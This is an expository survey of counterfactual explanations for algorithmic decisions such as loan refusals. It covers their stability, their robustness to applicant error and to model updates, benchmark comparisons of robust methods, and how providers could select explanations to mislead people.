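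It doesn't cover methods that return several explanations at once, and it doesn't show that the conflict arises in every model. The nearest counterfactual has both properties if the model is continuous, nothing restricts the changes, and every profile on a straight line between two approved profiles is also approved. A lender that uses a weighted sum of purely numerical features meets this condition. The lender in the running example doesn't, because there are no profiles between female and male. Fokkema and colleagues expect the conflict in most models used in practice, including decision trees, neural networks and even linear models with one squared feature.

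Methods differ in which property they give up. SmoothGrad averages the model's slope over slightly altered inputs, so its explanation never jumps. But for someone earning exactly 40 thousand, halfway between the two loans, the upward and downward slopes cancel out, and it returns zero, which shows no way to a loan. The nearest counterfactual always shows a way to a loan if one is within reach, but it jumps from "earn less" to "earn more" at 40 thousand. Fokkema and colleagues argue that recourse should come first, since it is the purpose of the explanation. They also warn against dismissing ties as rare, because even though few people earn exactly 40 thousand, those earning slightly less get the opposite advice from those earning slightly more.

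### Giving people more than one explanation

The obvious remedy is to report both options. In *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity*, Leofante and Potyka (2023) analyse a method that returns every counterfactual whose distance from the input is within a tolerance ε of the shortest. They prove that if two people receive the same decision and are less than ε/2 apart, the first person's nearest counterfactual also appears in the second person's list. Their distances to that counterfactual differ by less than ε/2, and so do their distances to their own nearest counterfactuals. For the second person, that counterfactual is therefore less than ε farther away than the nearest one.

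With a tolerance of 0.2, the women earning 40 and 41 thousand would both learn that a man earning 40 thousand or a woman earning 52 thousand would have got the loan. Their lists would also include countless small variations, such as an income of 52.1 thousand, so the full method isn't practical. Leofante and Potyka therefore approximate it with an algorithm that takes the nearest training records with the other decision, discards any that lie in nearly the same direction as one already kept, and moves the rest towards the person until they are close to the boundary.

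They compared their algorithm with DiCE on neural networks for five data sets, allowing at most five counterfactuals per person. They then slightly changed the person's data, generated a second list, and measured how far each counterfactual in one list was from its closest match in the other. The average distance for diabetes data was 0.21 with their algorithm and 0.33 with DiCE. For data on the popularity of online news, it was 0.88 with their algorithm and 1.73 with DiCE. Results varied a lot between people, so the advantage holds on average but not necessarily for each person. Their algorithm was also much faster, taking 0.02 seconds on the diabetes data, while DiCE took over a minute.

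### When is instability a fault?

When two options are about equally good for someone, it isn't obviously wrong to tell her about one and a similar person about the other. A large difference in the effort required is more worrying. Artelt and colleagues imagine two financially similar applicants, one of whom needs a slightly higher income while the other needs a much higher income and further changes.

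An exact search can't produce this outcome for two refused applicants who are close under its own distance, provided that the same approved profiles are open to both. The second applicant could always aim for the first one's counterfactual, so

shortest distance for x₂ ≤ d(x₁, x₂) + shortest distance for x₁

The women on 40 and 41 thousand are 0.09 apart, and their shortest distances differ by only 0.04. They are advised to change different features, but the changes take similar effort. If two similar applicants receive advice that differs greatly in distance, the likely cause is a poor search or a constraint that treats them differently. If the distances are similar but one change is far harder in real life, the distance is a poor measure of effort.

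This defence of instability works when an explanation is used as advice, but not when it is used to scrutinise the decision. The woman on 41 thousand is told only about her income, although a man with her record would have scored 3.05 and got the loan. She has as much reason to complain as the woman on 40 thousand, but she doesn't see the evidence because she earns one thousand more. Providers can also deliberately prepare models and training data so that counterfactual explanations mislead.

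### Following the advice inexactly

The nearest counterfactual usually leaves almost no margin for error. Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf (2021) prove in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* that the advice that takes the least effort fails under arbitrarily small errors in a person's data. They assume that larger changes require more effort, that a person who can make a change can also make a smaller version of it, and that any causal links between features have a common simple form. The second assumption excludes categorical features, where a single change can move someone further past the decision boundary than necessary. For example, when income is measured in units of 10 thousand, the nearest counterfactual for the woman on 41 thousand is a man with her record, who would still get the loan if his income were 1 thousand lower.

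Researchers tested the advice that required the least change, using logistic regression and neural networks on five data sets, and searched for the smallest disturbance to the input that would make it fail. Disturbances between a hundredth and a millionth of a standard deviation were enough. For age in the US census data, a hundredth of a standard deviation is about seven weeks.

For a weighted-sum model, the provider can simply raise the approval threshold in the search, though not in the actual decision, by the largest loss of points it wants to guard against. Suppose the refused applicant's income could fall 2 thousand short and her recorded employment could be half a year too long. She could then lose 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 points, so the search should aim for 3.2, and the advice becomes to raise her income by 16 thousand instead of 12 thousand. In the tests, this method withstood every disturbance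 up to the size it was designed for. The version for neural networks withstood small disturbances but sometimes failed for larger ones.

Planning for setbacks can also change which feature the explanation names. *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations* (Virgolin and Fracaros, 2022) adds the size of the change needed to make up for the worst expected setback to the size of the original change. Suppose sex is locked, income is measured in units of 10 thousand, and employment in units of 2 years. A raise of 12 thousand then has a size of 1.2, and three more years of employment have a size of 1.5, so the explanation names income. But if her income could fall 4 thousand short, the total for the raise is 1.6. If her years employed can't fall short, their total stays at 1.5, and the explanation names employment because it is the smaller change.

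Virgolin and Fracaros distinguish such setbacks from unexpected changes in features the person was supposed to leave alone. A setback in a feature she is changing always undoes an optimal counterfactual, but she can recover by continuing in the same direction. A change in one of the other features may be permanent. In their example, someone does what the explanation recommends, but inflation rises in the meantime and the bank stops granting such loans. These changes are also harder to plan for, because checking the worst case isn't enough. Virgolin and Fracaros instead try 64 random disturbances and record the share that don't change the favourable decision, which gives an estimate but no guarantee.

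Ordinary searches rarely find robust counterfactuals by chance. The researchers compared the best counterfactual from an ordinary search with the best from one that allowed for both kinds of disturbance. For random forests, the two roughly matched in 54% of cases in data on house prices, 27% in credit data, 6% in reoffending data and almost none in income data. These figures depend on disturbances that the researchers chose by judgement, such as savings 10% lower than planned. They also understate robustness somewhat, because a counterfactual can withstand most disturbances without being the best choice for withstanding them.

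A safety margin makes the advice more reliable, but the applicant has to do more to follow it, and sometimes no robust advice exists even though ordinary advice does. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore want lenders to share the burden. They train the model to rely less on features that people can't change and, near the training data, to behave more like a weighted sum of the features. This increased the share of people for whom they found robust advice, sometimes doubling it. Accuracy fell on only two of the five data sets, by up to 3%.

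## Does the advice still work after the model is updated?

The refused applicant gets the raise of 12 thousand that the lender advised and applies again. With an income of 52 thousand and 2 years employed, she scores exactly 3. But the lender has since raised its threshold to 3.1, so it refuses her again. She would have needed an income of 54 thousand. A method that gave the same answer on every run, and similar answers to similar people, would not have prevented this, because the lender changed its threshold after giving the advice.

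The same thing can happen even if the threshold stays at 3, because lenders retrain their models on new data, which changes the weights. If the new model gives 0.048 points per thousand of income instead of 0.05, she scores about 2.9 and is still refused.

Removing a single record from the training data can invalidate some of the advice. In *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles*, Dutta, Long and colleagues (2022) trained a model made of many decision trees on the German credit data, then removed one record and retrained it with the same settings. For two methods that look for the closest counterfactual, only about 73% of the explanations were still valid. When the explanation instead copied the nearest approved record, 92.5% were still valid, probably because real records seldom lie right on the decision boundary.

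### Equally accurate models

A lender may also switch to a model that is different but no better. Vidal and Ferry point out that a prediction task rarely has a single best model, because several models can be almost equally accurate while relying on different features. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity, or the Rashomon effect.

Suppose a second model is just as accurate on the lender's records, but gives 0.04 points per thousand of income, 0.35 per year employed and nothing for sex. The threshold is 3 in both models.

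| Applicant's data | Score, current model | Score, second model |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Raise of 12 thousand | 3.0 | 2.78 |
| 3 more years employed | 3.0 | 3.35 |
| Male instead of female | 3.0 | 2.3 |

Both models reject the loan applicant, but only the advice to work three more years is valid for both. If the lender tells her to raise her income instead, whether that advice is valid depends on an arbitrary choice between two equally good models.

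Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, measured how often advice generated for one model also worked on others with similar error rates. They used two credit data sets, Give Me Some Credit and HELOC, which covers home equity credit lines. Two of the methods they tested, including the one by Ustun and colleagues, looked for small changes. The third, which they developed themselves, stayed close to the data of real people. Its advice transferred to the other models more often in nearly every test, but it required larger changes.

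Advice generated for one type of model could transfer very poorly to another. When advice for a weighted-sum model of the HELOC data was tested on random forests, no method's advice worked in more than about 15% of cases. The researchers' mathematical analysis helps explain why advice can fail to transfer even between models with similar accuracy. The extra effort a person may need to satisfy the second model depends on how differently the two models treat the people they refuse, and overall accuracy is a poor measure of that difference.

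### Robust to which models?

No counterfactual can stay valid after every possible change to the model. Dutta and colleagues prove that for any model made of decision trees, there is another that invalidates all of the first model's counterfactuals for a given data set. They add that advice shouldn't always stay valid. If the economy changes drastically, a lender may have good reasons to ask applicants for something different.

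A claim of robustness to model change therefore has to state which future models it covers. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, define it as a probability:

R(x′) = probability that f approves x′, for a model f drawn at random from a stated set

Suppose the lender keeps its weights, and its next threshold is equally likely to be 2.9, 3, 3.1 or 3.2. A raise of 12 thousand then has a robustness of 50%, a raise of 14 thousand has a robustness of 75%, and a raise of 16 thousand has a robustness of 100%. If the lender rules out 3.2, the robustness of the 14 thousand raise also becomes 100%, because there are fewer possible future models and not because the advice is better.

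### Building in a margin

Methods for robust counterfactuals differ mainly in how they represent the future models. The oldest of those below is ROAR, from Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*. It prepares for the worst case by solving

min over x″, max over δ:  loss of the shifted model f_δ at x″ + λ · cost(x, x″)

Here δ is a shift in the model's weights within a chosen limit, and the loss is high when the shifted model is far from approving x″. The algorithm starts with the applicant's actual data and finds the permitted shift that produces the highest loss. It then changes her data slightly to lower the total of loss and cost under that shift, and repeats both steps until the total stops falling.

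If each weight in the loan model can shift by up to 0.002, the worst case for her is a weight of 0.048 points per thousand of income and 0.198 per year. The raise of 12 thousand then takes her only to 2.89 points, and she needs an income of about 54.3 thousand. ROAR may recommend a lower income than this, because it balances the loss against the difficulty of the change. For complicated models, it also replaces the model with a local weighted sum, and Kostrzewa and colleagues warn that this approximation can introduce errors. *Optimal Robust Recourse with Lᵖ-Bounded Model Change* (2025) keeps the same worst-case framework but offers new algorithms for solving it.

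*Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) presents RNCE, a method that uses proof instead of approximation. It turns every weight into an interval and calculates the range of scores that could result. With the same limit of 0.002, an income of 52 thousand gives a range of 2.89 to 3.11. Some of these scores are below 3, so RNCE can't certify that income. An income of 55 thousand gives 3.04 to 3.26, so every model within the limit approves it. RNCE searches the training data for the nearest record that passes this test. It can then move that record towards the applicant in small steps for as long as the certificate holds.

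For a weighted sum, the calculation takes one line. For a neural network, a solver has to find the lowest score that any combination of shifted weights could produce. Marzari, Leofante and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, prove that deciding whether a counterfactual is robust in this sense is as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general algorithm. They therefore propose APΔS, which tests random shifts instead of all of them. If n random models all approve the counterfactual, then

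confidence that at least a share R of the possible shifts would leave it valid = 1 − Rⁿ

If the true share of approving models were below 99.5%, the chance that 1,378 random models would all approve would be less than 0.995 to the power of 1,378, or about 0.1%. So 1,378 approvals give 99.9% confidence that the share is at least 99.5%. To find the largest model shift a counterfactual can withstand, APΔS doubles the permitted shift until one of the sampled models refuses, then narrows down the limit. To generate an explanation, it tries counterfactuals at increasing distances until one passes.

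RobX, the method by Dutta and colleagues, doesn't construct any future models. It draws random points around a candidate and asks the current model for its probability of approval at each one. The candidate's stability is

stability = average probability − standard deviation

Probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 have the same average as 1.0, 1.0 and 0.4, but the first set has a stability of 0.72 and the second 0.52. If a candidate's stability is below a chosen threshold, RobX moves it towards an approved training record that meets the threshold. This assumes that places where the current model gives high, steady probabilities will stay favourable after retraining. Kostrzewa and colleagues object that the method also requires the model's probabilities to be realistic, and that users have to tune the threshold for each data set.

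BetaRCE, introduced in *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change* (Stępka, Stefanowski and Lango, 2024), is the most direct of these methods. The user specifies which model changes are admissible, such as new random seeds, other training settings or slightly different data. BetaRCE trains a sample of models with such changes in advance and counts how many give the candidate counterfactual the desired outcome. From this count, it calculates a conservative lower estimate of the share of all admissible models that would do the same. If the estimate is too low, it searches nearby for a better candidate.

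With 32 models, a required share of 90% and 95% confidence, a candidate passes only if all 32 models approve it. The lower estimate is then about 94%, but a single refusal reduces it to about 88%. BetaRCE can start from any counterfactual method, so it can preserve some of that method's other qualities.

Kostrzewa and colleagues train a single model of where realistic data lie at each level of agreement among retrained classifiers, so a user can require more agreement without retraining that model. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) describes a method that produces plausible counterfactuals with a proven bound on their validity for model changes of a given size.

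### Eight methods, the same changes

Most of these methods did well in their creators' tests, but each team chose which model changes to test, and the results can differ greatly. Marzari and colleagues retrained a network on diabetes data with additional records and found that only 14% of ROAR's counterfactuals were valid afterwards. Kostrzewa and Zięba tested their own configuration of ROAR on diabetes data and found that about 91% of requests led to advice that still worked after the model changed, averaged over several kinds of change.

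Kostrzewa and Zięba's benchmark, published in September 2026, tests every method against the same model changes. It uses data on breast cancer, diabetes, wine quality and HELOC. For each data set, the researchers trained five neural networks and generated counterfactuals for up to 250 unfavourable predictions per network. They then tested the counterfactuals, unchanged, on 1,000 models altered by eight kinds of change, which affected predictions to different degrees.

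| Change to the model | Test predictions that changed |
|---|---|
| Resampled training data | 4.9% |
| Different network size | 4.7% |
| New random starting weights | 4.6% |
| Some training labels flipped | 3.7% |
| Different training settings | 3.1% |
| Records added | 2.2% |
| Records deleted | 1.9% |
| Small random shifts in the weights | 1.0% |

ROAR, RNCE and APΔS are designed to find counterfactuals that stay valid when the model's weights shift slightly, the kind of change that altered the fewest predictions. On the breast cancer data, 94% of APΔS's counterfactuals stayed valid after such shifts. Retraining the same network on the same data from new random starting weights left only 11% valid, and changing the network's size left 16% valid.

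APΔS was much more robust on the HELOC data than on the breast cancer data, apparently because it was set to withstand larger shifts in the network's weights. Its average robustness over all eight changes was 94.7% for HELOC and 58.5% for breast cancer. The researchers set the size of these shifts by briefly updating each network on new data and measuring how far its weights moved, which gave a limit of nearly 0.05 for HELOC and about 0.008 for breast cancer.

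The HELOC results are the most relevant to lending. The benchmark also includes RBR, which guards against shifts in the data, and two ordinary methods for comparison. Distance is the average change per feature, measured in median absolute deviations.

| Method | Stayed valid, if valid at first | Requests that led to lasting advice | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 52.1% | 52.0% | 0.44 |
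| Nearest approved record | 83.1% | 83.1% | 0.86 |
| RBR | 66.8% | 65.2% | 0.49 |
| ROAR | 92.7% | 86.2% | 0.48 |
| APΔS | 94.7% | 93.8% | 0.36 |
| BetaRCE | 97.8% | 97.7% | 0.92 |
| RNCE | 99.2% | 99.2% | 0.95 |
| RobX, moderate threshold | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.96 |
| RobX, strict threshold | 100.0% | 100.0% | 1.37 |

On average, nearly half of the ordinary counterfactuals from the 2017 method failed on the altered models, although those models mostly agreed with the originals. RobX was the most reliable method, with a robustness of at least 99.4% for every data set and kind of model change, but its advice required more than twice as much change as that of APΔS. On HELOC, the stricter threshold made the advice 43% more demanding with no visible gain in robustness.

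A large change doesn't by itself make the advice robust to model updates. The nearest approved training record is almost as far from the original input as RNCE's answer, but it is 16 percentage points less robust. RNCE also uses training records, but it skips those that a small shift in the model's weights could invalidate, and this simple filter seems to remove most of the fragile ones.

The second and third columns of the table differ because some methods return no counterfactual, or one that doesn't work even on the original model. The gap was widest for ROAR on the wine data. On average, 93.1% of its valid counterfactuals survived the changes, a rate similar to that of the better methods. But this robustness score excludes invalid outputs, which don't help the people who receive them. Only 72.8% of ROAR's outputs were valid on the original model, so only 67.8% of requests led to lasting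 advice.

These figures are averages over model changes that the researchers chose, and a real lender may update its model in other ways. The benchmark also uses only neural networks and numerical features. It lets every feature change, so it doesn't measure how much harder it is to find robust advice when an applicant can't change some of them.

### What a certificate covers

The collapse of APΔS on the breast cancer data is consistent with its certificate, which guarantees only that the counterfactual would very probably remain valid after a random shift of a given size in the current network's weights. The certificate doesn't cover a network trained from new starting weights. Similarly, a proof that a raise of 14 thousand is enough at any threshold up to 3.1 remains correct if the lender moves the threshold to 3.3, but it doesn't help the applicant.

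A larger limit doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Two networks can make similar predictions with very different weights. For example, swapping two of a network's internal units, along with their connections, leaves its output unchanged. Kostrzewa and Zięba set the limit for APΔS using independently trained networks. On breast cancer data, the limit rose from about 0.008 to more than 0.6, and APΔS found no counterfactual for any of the cases they tried. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that full retraining can change the weights by an arbitrarily large amount. They suggest testing limits on a sample of counterfactuals and choosing the smallest limit for which all of them remain valid after retraining.

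Conversely, advice can remain valid under much larger model changes than its certificate covers. On one credit data set, Marzari and colleagues generated counterfactuals certified for weight shifts of up to 0.05. Retraining moved the weights by as much as 1.28, yet every counterfactual remained valid. In the 2026 benchmark, RNCE's certificates covered shifts of only 0.005, but its advice also remained valid after almost all retraining. Kostrzewa and Zięba attribute this to how they retrained the networks and warn that another procedure could invalidate many of the same counterfactuals. Such results therefore don't justify a provider's guarantee that its advice will remain valid.

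The lender could give a much simpler guarantee by recording its advice and approving anyone who follows it, whatever the current model predicts. Dutta and colleagues consider this but object that it requires a lot of storage, and that two nearly identical applicants could get different decisions because only one of them had received the advice. The storage objection seems weak for a lender that keeps its refusal letters anyway. The fairness objection is more serious, although it is also unfair to break a promise to someone who spent years following the advice.

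### Advice that undermines itself

The advice itself can also change the model. If many people follow the same advice, they change the data from which the next model learns. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) shows that this change can make the advice fail.

Their example is a company that uses a model to choose whom to interview for software jobs. The model favours people with a master's degree and people who are active on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A refused applicant could get a degree, which teaches useful skills, or run a tool that posts trivial code changes every day. If many applicants run the tool, activity on GitHub stops indicating skill. The retrained model then gives it no weight, and the applicants who followed the advice by running the tool no longer benefit.

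A degree helps make someone qualified, while GitHub activity is mostly an effect of being qualified. In the loan example, suppose that long employment predicts repayment only because reliable people tend to keep their jobs. If refused applicants stay in their jobs for three more years just to get a loan, length of employment becomes a worse sign of reliability. The next model might give 0.1 points per year of employment instead of 0.2, and our applicant would score only 2.5 after her three years.

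König and colleagues compare ordinary counterfactuals, causal recourse and improvement-focused recourse. Causal recourse accounts for how changing one feature affects others. Improvement-focused recourse looks for the easiest action that is likely to make the person actually qualified, so it recommends changing only the causes of being qualified. They tested all three methods on five types of artificial data and on real data about college grades, then retrained each model on data, a third of which came from people who had followed the advice. On the college data, these people's acceptance rate fell by nearly 80% for ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse. For improvement-focused recourse, the rate stayed the same in every setting.

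The researchers deliberately made effects easier to change than causes, so the first two methods always recommended changing effects. The experiment therefore shows how badly such advice can fail, but it doesn't measure how often real lenders give it. The researchers also assumed that everyone who was refused followed the advice, which made the shift in the data larger than it would usually be.

Acting only on causes isn't always safe either, as another of their examples shows. Suppose 45% of people without a degree are qualified, and 55% of people with one. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but among people without a degree, only the qualified are. A model that accepts anyone with at least a 50% chance of being qualified will refuse only people with neither a degree nor GitHub activity. If all of them then get a degree, only 18% become qualified, because the degree makes a small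 difference and they were the weakest candidates. But they now have the same profile as the other graduates. If they supply a fifth of the data for the next model, the qualified share of people with that profile falls from 55% to 43%, and the model refuses all of them, including those who had a degree from the start.

In this example, the advice doesn't depend on GitHub activity, which is an effect, but the decision to refuse someone does. König and colleagues prove that advice about causes remains valid if neither the model nor the advice relies on effects, or if certain conditions hold for the unobserved influences on a person. But removing effects from a model may make it much less accurate. The provider also needs to know which features are causes, and complete causal knowledge is rare. König and colleagues' case for recommending only causes is still strong, because someone who becomes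 more creditworthy has gained something even if the lender refuses them again.

### Which features do robust methods name?

Robustness scores don't measure whether a robust method changes different features from an ordinary one. Kostrzewa and Zięba report validity and distance, but not which features change or how many. The comparisons by Jiang and colleagues and by Marzari and colleagues also focus on validity, distance and plausibility.

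Pawelczyk and colleagues come closest to an answer. In the Give Me Some Credit data, three features count how often a person has paid late, each for a different length of delay. The method by Ustun and colleagues often left some or all of these unchanged because it looked for small changes. The more robust method brought them close to the values of people who pay on time. Someone with a history of late payments could therefore learn from the more robust method, but not from the other, that this history matters.

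Some robust methods probably also produce longer explanations, which list more features. RobX moves a candidate towards a training record, and RNCE may return such a record unaltered, so both will probably change most numerical features, like other methods that copy records. Many of these changes would add to the margin without being needed to change the original decision.

A robustness requirement limits the provider's choice, because the current model approves every profile that all the future models approve, and some that they don't. But the requirement can rule out the explanation that the applicant most needs to see. Suppose the lender locks no features and wants advice that holds for any threshold up to 3.1. Changing her sex to male would raise her score only to 3, and no other value of sex would raise it further. A raise of 14 thousand or three and a half more years of employment would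 bring it to 3.1. If the lender also insists on changing only one feature, sex can't appear in the explanation, and the lender can truthfully say that it chose the advice for its reliability.

The choice of which future models to guard against can also determine which feature the explanation changes. With sex locked and distance measured in units of 10 thousand for income and 2 years for employment, the ordinary explanation changes income. Suppose the lender guards against the weight for income falling by a quarter, to 0.0375, but assumes that the weight for employment is stable. The applicant would then need either a raise of 29.3 thousand (a distance of 2.93) or 5.5 more years of employment (a distance of 2.75). Because employment is now the shorter distance, the explanation changes it instead of income, even though the model that refused her is the same.

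König and colleagues add that institutions could use recourse to steer applicants towards the institutions' own goals, which may conflict with the applicants' goals. Robustness doesn't prevent this, and it is irrelevant to some uses of an explanation. If the applicant wants to complain that the lender would have approved a man with her record, her complaint is about the model that refused her, regardless of what next year's model would do.

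## What does one explanation tell its recipient, and who gains from choosing it?

The refused applicant learns little from a letter telling her that she would have got the loan with an income of 52 thousand, even if the lender never changes its model. She already knew the model's decision for her own profile, and the letter adds its decision for one other.

### What follows from a valid counterfactual

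The letter gives her two facts, f(x) = refused and f(x′) = approved, where x is her record and x′ differs from it only in income. Some conclusions follow from these facts, but several that seem natural don't.

| Conclusion | Does it follow? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An income of 52 thousand would have been enough | Yes | This is what validity means |
| The model uses income | Yes | The two profiles differ in nothing else |
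| She needed a higher income | No | Three more years of employment would also have been enough |
| The model ignores sex | No | It gives men 0.6 points |
| Income counted most against her | No | The search looks for a small change, not for the most influential feature |
| Any income above 52 thousand would have been enough | No | It is true of this model, but some models refuse people again at higher values |
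| She will get the loan once she earns 52 thousand | No | The rest of her record may have changed by then |

If the letter named both income and years employed, she could be sure only that the model uses at least one of them. The other might play no part in the decision. Fernández-Loría and colleagues rule out this possibility by accepting only irreducible explanations.

The feature in the letter can even be the one with the lowest importance score. Sex had the smallest of the applicant's SHAP scores, yet with units of 10 thousand and 2 years, it was the feature that the explanation named. Fernández-Loría and colleagues construct a more extreme case with three features that are each 0 or 1:

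score = A₁ + A₂ + 10·A₁·A₃ + 10·A₂·A₃

The decision is positive if the score is at least 1. When all three features are 1, the score is 22, and SHAP assigns 10 points to A₃ and 6 each to A₁ and A₂. Setting A₃ to 0 still leaves a score of 2, so the decision stays positive. Only setting both A₁ and A₂ to 0 reverses it. A₃ contributes most to the score but has no effect on the decision, so which feature matters most depends on whether we are explaining the score or the decision.

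Explanations that mention race or sex raise a further difficulty. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) discusses Nora, whose mortgage application fails but would have succeeded if she had not been Latina. To make sense of this, we have to imagine a Nora who differs only in race, and the paper challenges such suppositions for race, gender and sexual orientation. A woman who had lived as a man might have had a different career and income. This objection is strong if the explanation is read as a claim about a different life, but weaker if the claim is only that the software would have approved the same form with a different entry in one box. Fernández-Loría and colleagues make a similar distinction: anyone who can change a system's inputs can observe what causes its decisions, but this need not reveal what causes anything outside the system. The narrower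 claim about the software is already useful for a complaint about discrimination.

### Four hidden assumptions

In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) ask what has to be true for a counterfactual explanation to help someone. They discuss counterfactuals together with the "principal reasons" that US credit law requires lenders to give, such as "length of employment". Both kinds of explanation highlight a few features and leave out the rest.

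Both also assume that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. But the applicant can't change her income alone. As we saw earlier, if she changes jobs, her years employed drop to zero and she needs 20 thousand more, not the 12 thousand stated in the letter. If she stays for another year and then gets a raise, she needs only 8 thousand more, because the extra year adds 0.2 points. The letter doesn't mention employment, so she may not know that it counts. Barocas and colleagues warn that people can fail because nobody told them what to leave unchanged.

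The second assumption is that the training data can supply a common scale for the features. The earlier examples showed how arbitrary such a scale is, and it doesn't reflect how hard a change is for a particular person. More seriously, Barocas and colleagues worry that searching for easy changes may conceal that a decision depended largely on race, and may also lead people to believe that the outcome was under their control.

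Explanations also leave out how a change would affect the rest of a person's life. Someone offered a job with better health insurance would probably be wrong to turn it down just because a lender named length of employment. A higher income has benefits far beyond credit, so it may be worth pursuing even when another change would get the loan with less effort.

The last assumption is that the model is stable, monotonic and limited to yes or no. A model is monotonic if moving further in the recommended direction never hurts. Barocas and colleagues imagine one that favours people with two to four years in their job over those with five or more, so an applicant who waits too long is worse off. Real lenders also set an interest rate, rather than only saying yes or no. Suppose our lender offers an expensive loan at a score of 3 and a cheap one at 3.5. The applicant needs a raise of 12 thousand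 for the first and 22 thousand for the second. If the letter mentions only the 12 thousand, she may never learn that the cheap loan exists.

A lender could give a rejected applicant better advice if it knew more about her health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because she would have to give up her privacy to receive advice that respects her choices. People tell such things to lawyers, who have a legal duty to act in their clients' interest, but a lender has no such duty to an applicant it has refused.

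### Is there a true reason to report?

An explanation has to leave things out, and Barocas and colleagues argue that deciding what to omit gives the provider a new kind of power. The lender could let the applicant choose which of the two loans above to aim for, or it could choose for her, picking either the one it thinks is right for her or the one that earns the lender more.

How much this power matters depends on whether the two sides want the same thing. Bordt and colleagues call the context cooperative if they do and adversarial if they don't. Engineers debugging their own model benefit from more than 100 counterfactuals for one person, since any of them might expose a fault. In an adversarial context, a lender with that many to choose from can pick one that is of little use to the applicant. Bordt and colleagues also doubt that explanations build trust in this context as they do between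 people. We come to trust an expert whose explanations have held up many times, and the expert has a reputation to lose. A lender that writes one letter to an applicant it may never deal with again has much less to lose.

Bordt and colleagues argue that there is generally no single true reason that we could require the lender to report. They argue this partly because a model has access only to the recorded features. If nobody recorded whether patients smoke, an explanation of a diagnosis may cite age when smoking caused the disease. Even if we ask only about the model, they argue, every explanation method depends on a choice of what to measure, such as the distance to the decision boundary or the contribution to the score, and no mathematical fact makes one choice correct.

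The loan example supports them. We know every weight in the lender's model, and the refusal still has three correct explanations, so the ambiguity doesn't come from ignorance about the model. Their conclusion doesn't apply to every question, though. "Why did the model refuse her?" has many answers, but "Would it have approved a man with her record?" has only one. A good answer also depends on who is asking. Fernández-Loría and colleagues suggest that a manager who wonders why the system rejected an application may be satisfied to hear that the applicant's income was below average, while the applicant would be better served by a comparison with similar people who got credit. A lender can be faulted for answering a question about discrimination with advice about income, but not for failing to find the one true reason.

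### What a provider could gain

In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals and colleagues sort the motives for choosing a self-serving explanation into three groups: avoiding liability, promoting beliefs and increasing profit.

The best-studied way to avoid liability is fairwashing, or using explanations to make an unfair model look fair. A bank that favours one demographic group could tell a rejected applicant from another group that they would have been accepted with double the income, but not that they would also have been accepted as a member of the favoured group. Providers could also use explanations to shift blame. For example, after a crash, the maker of a self-driving car could choose an explanation that points to human error instead of a design flaw.

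To illustrate how the choice of explanations can promote beliefs, Goethals and colleagues imagine an organisation that wants stricter immigration rules and has a model that predicts how well immigrants will integrate. The organisation could publish explanations that name language skills and employment, and omit those that name government support. The published explanations would all be true of the model, but the public might take them as facts about society.

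Goethals and colleagues' category of beliefs also includes providers that give better advice to the people they prefer. Suppose two women with the same record as the refused applicant apply to the lender. It tells one that a raise of 12 thousand would have been enough and the other that 30 thousand would have been. Both statements are true, because a valid counterfactual doesn't have to be the smallest one. The second woman may give up, or spend years working towards 18 thousand more than she needed. The model gives both women the same decision, so checking only the lender's decisions wouldn't reveal the unequal advice.

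An organisation may choose an explanation for profit, even when it isn't trying to hide anything. A healthcare provider might favour explanations that lead to expensive treatments, and an insurer those that lead to cheap ones. In *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities*, Greene, Martens and colleagues (2023) propose making money more directly, by selling advertising beside explanations. In their example, an employer turns down a job applicant and explains that listing the programming language Python on their CV would have led to an interview. An online platform then auctions the space next to this explanation in less than a tenth of a second, and a company that sells Python courses wins. For refused loans, they expect bids from bankruptcy lawyers and debt consolidation firms. The employer or lender would get a share of the revenue, much as websites get 68% from Google's AdSense network.

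Greene and colleagues see benefits in this. Advertising could pay for explanations that companies otherwise have little reason to offer, and an applicant who needs to learn Python may be glad to see the course. But they also see risks. Every explanation creates advertising space, and advertisers would probably pay most to reach people who have just been refused, so a provider could earn more by rejecting more applicants or using a worse model. The provider could also add unnecessary features to an explanation to attract more bidders, producing what they call a spam explanation. In one design, the provider would submit several explanations and advertisers would decide which one the applicant sees, although Greene and colleagues doubt that banks and employers would agree to this.

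In the loan example, advertising could also influence which explanation the lender chooses. Training companies might pay to appear beside an explanation that names income, but hardly anyone sells a product that goes with "a man would have got the loan". A lender that earns some of its revenue from advertising would have a reason to avoid the second explanation, even if it had never thought about hiding discrimination.

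All of these cases are hypothetical. Goethals and colleagues describe what providers could do, and the advertising platform is only a proposal. Greene and colleagues mention a real model that a provider might want to protect, a recruiting tool that Amazon scrapped after discovering that it was biased against women, but that case didn't involve a selectively chosen explanation. They also noted in 2023 that companies rarely gave consumers algorithmic explanations, which would have limited the opportunities for misuse. The argument for taking the motives seriously therefore rests on providers' incentives and how easily they can select explanations, rather than on documented abuse.

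### Letting the recipient choose

Having many explanations can also help the recipient. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan designed DiCE to return several different counterfactuals so that people could pick one that suits them. Fernández-Loría and colleagues instead assign a penalty to changing each feature, and their search starts with the changes that move the score most relative to their penalty. In their example, a system warns a man that he has a high risk of a heart attack. Telling him that a woman would not have received the warning is useless. If changing gender has an infinite penalty, the search looks for a combination of changes with lower penalties, such as adjusting several daily habits.

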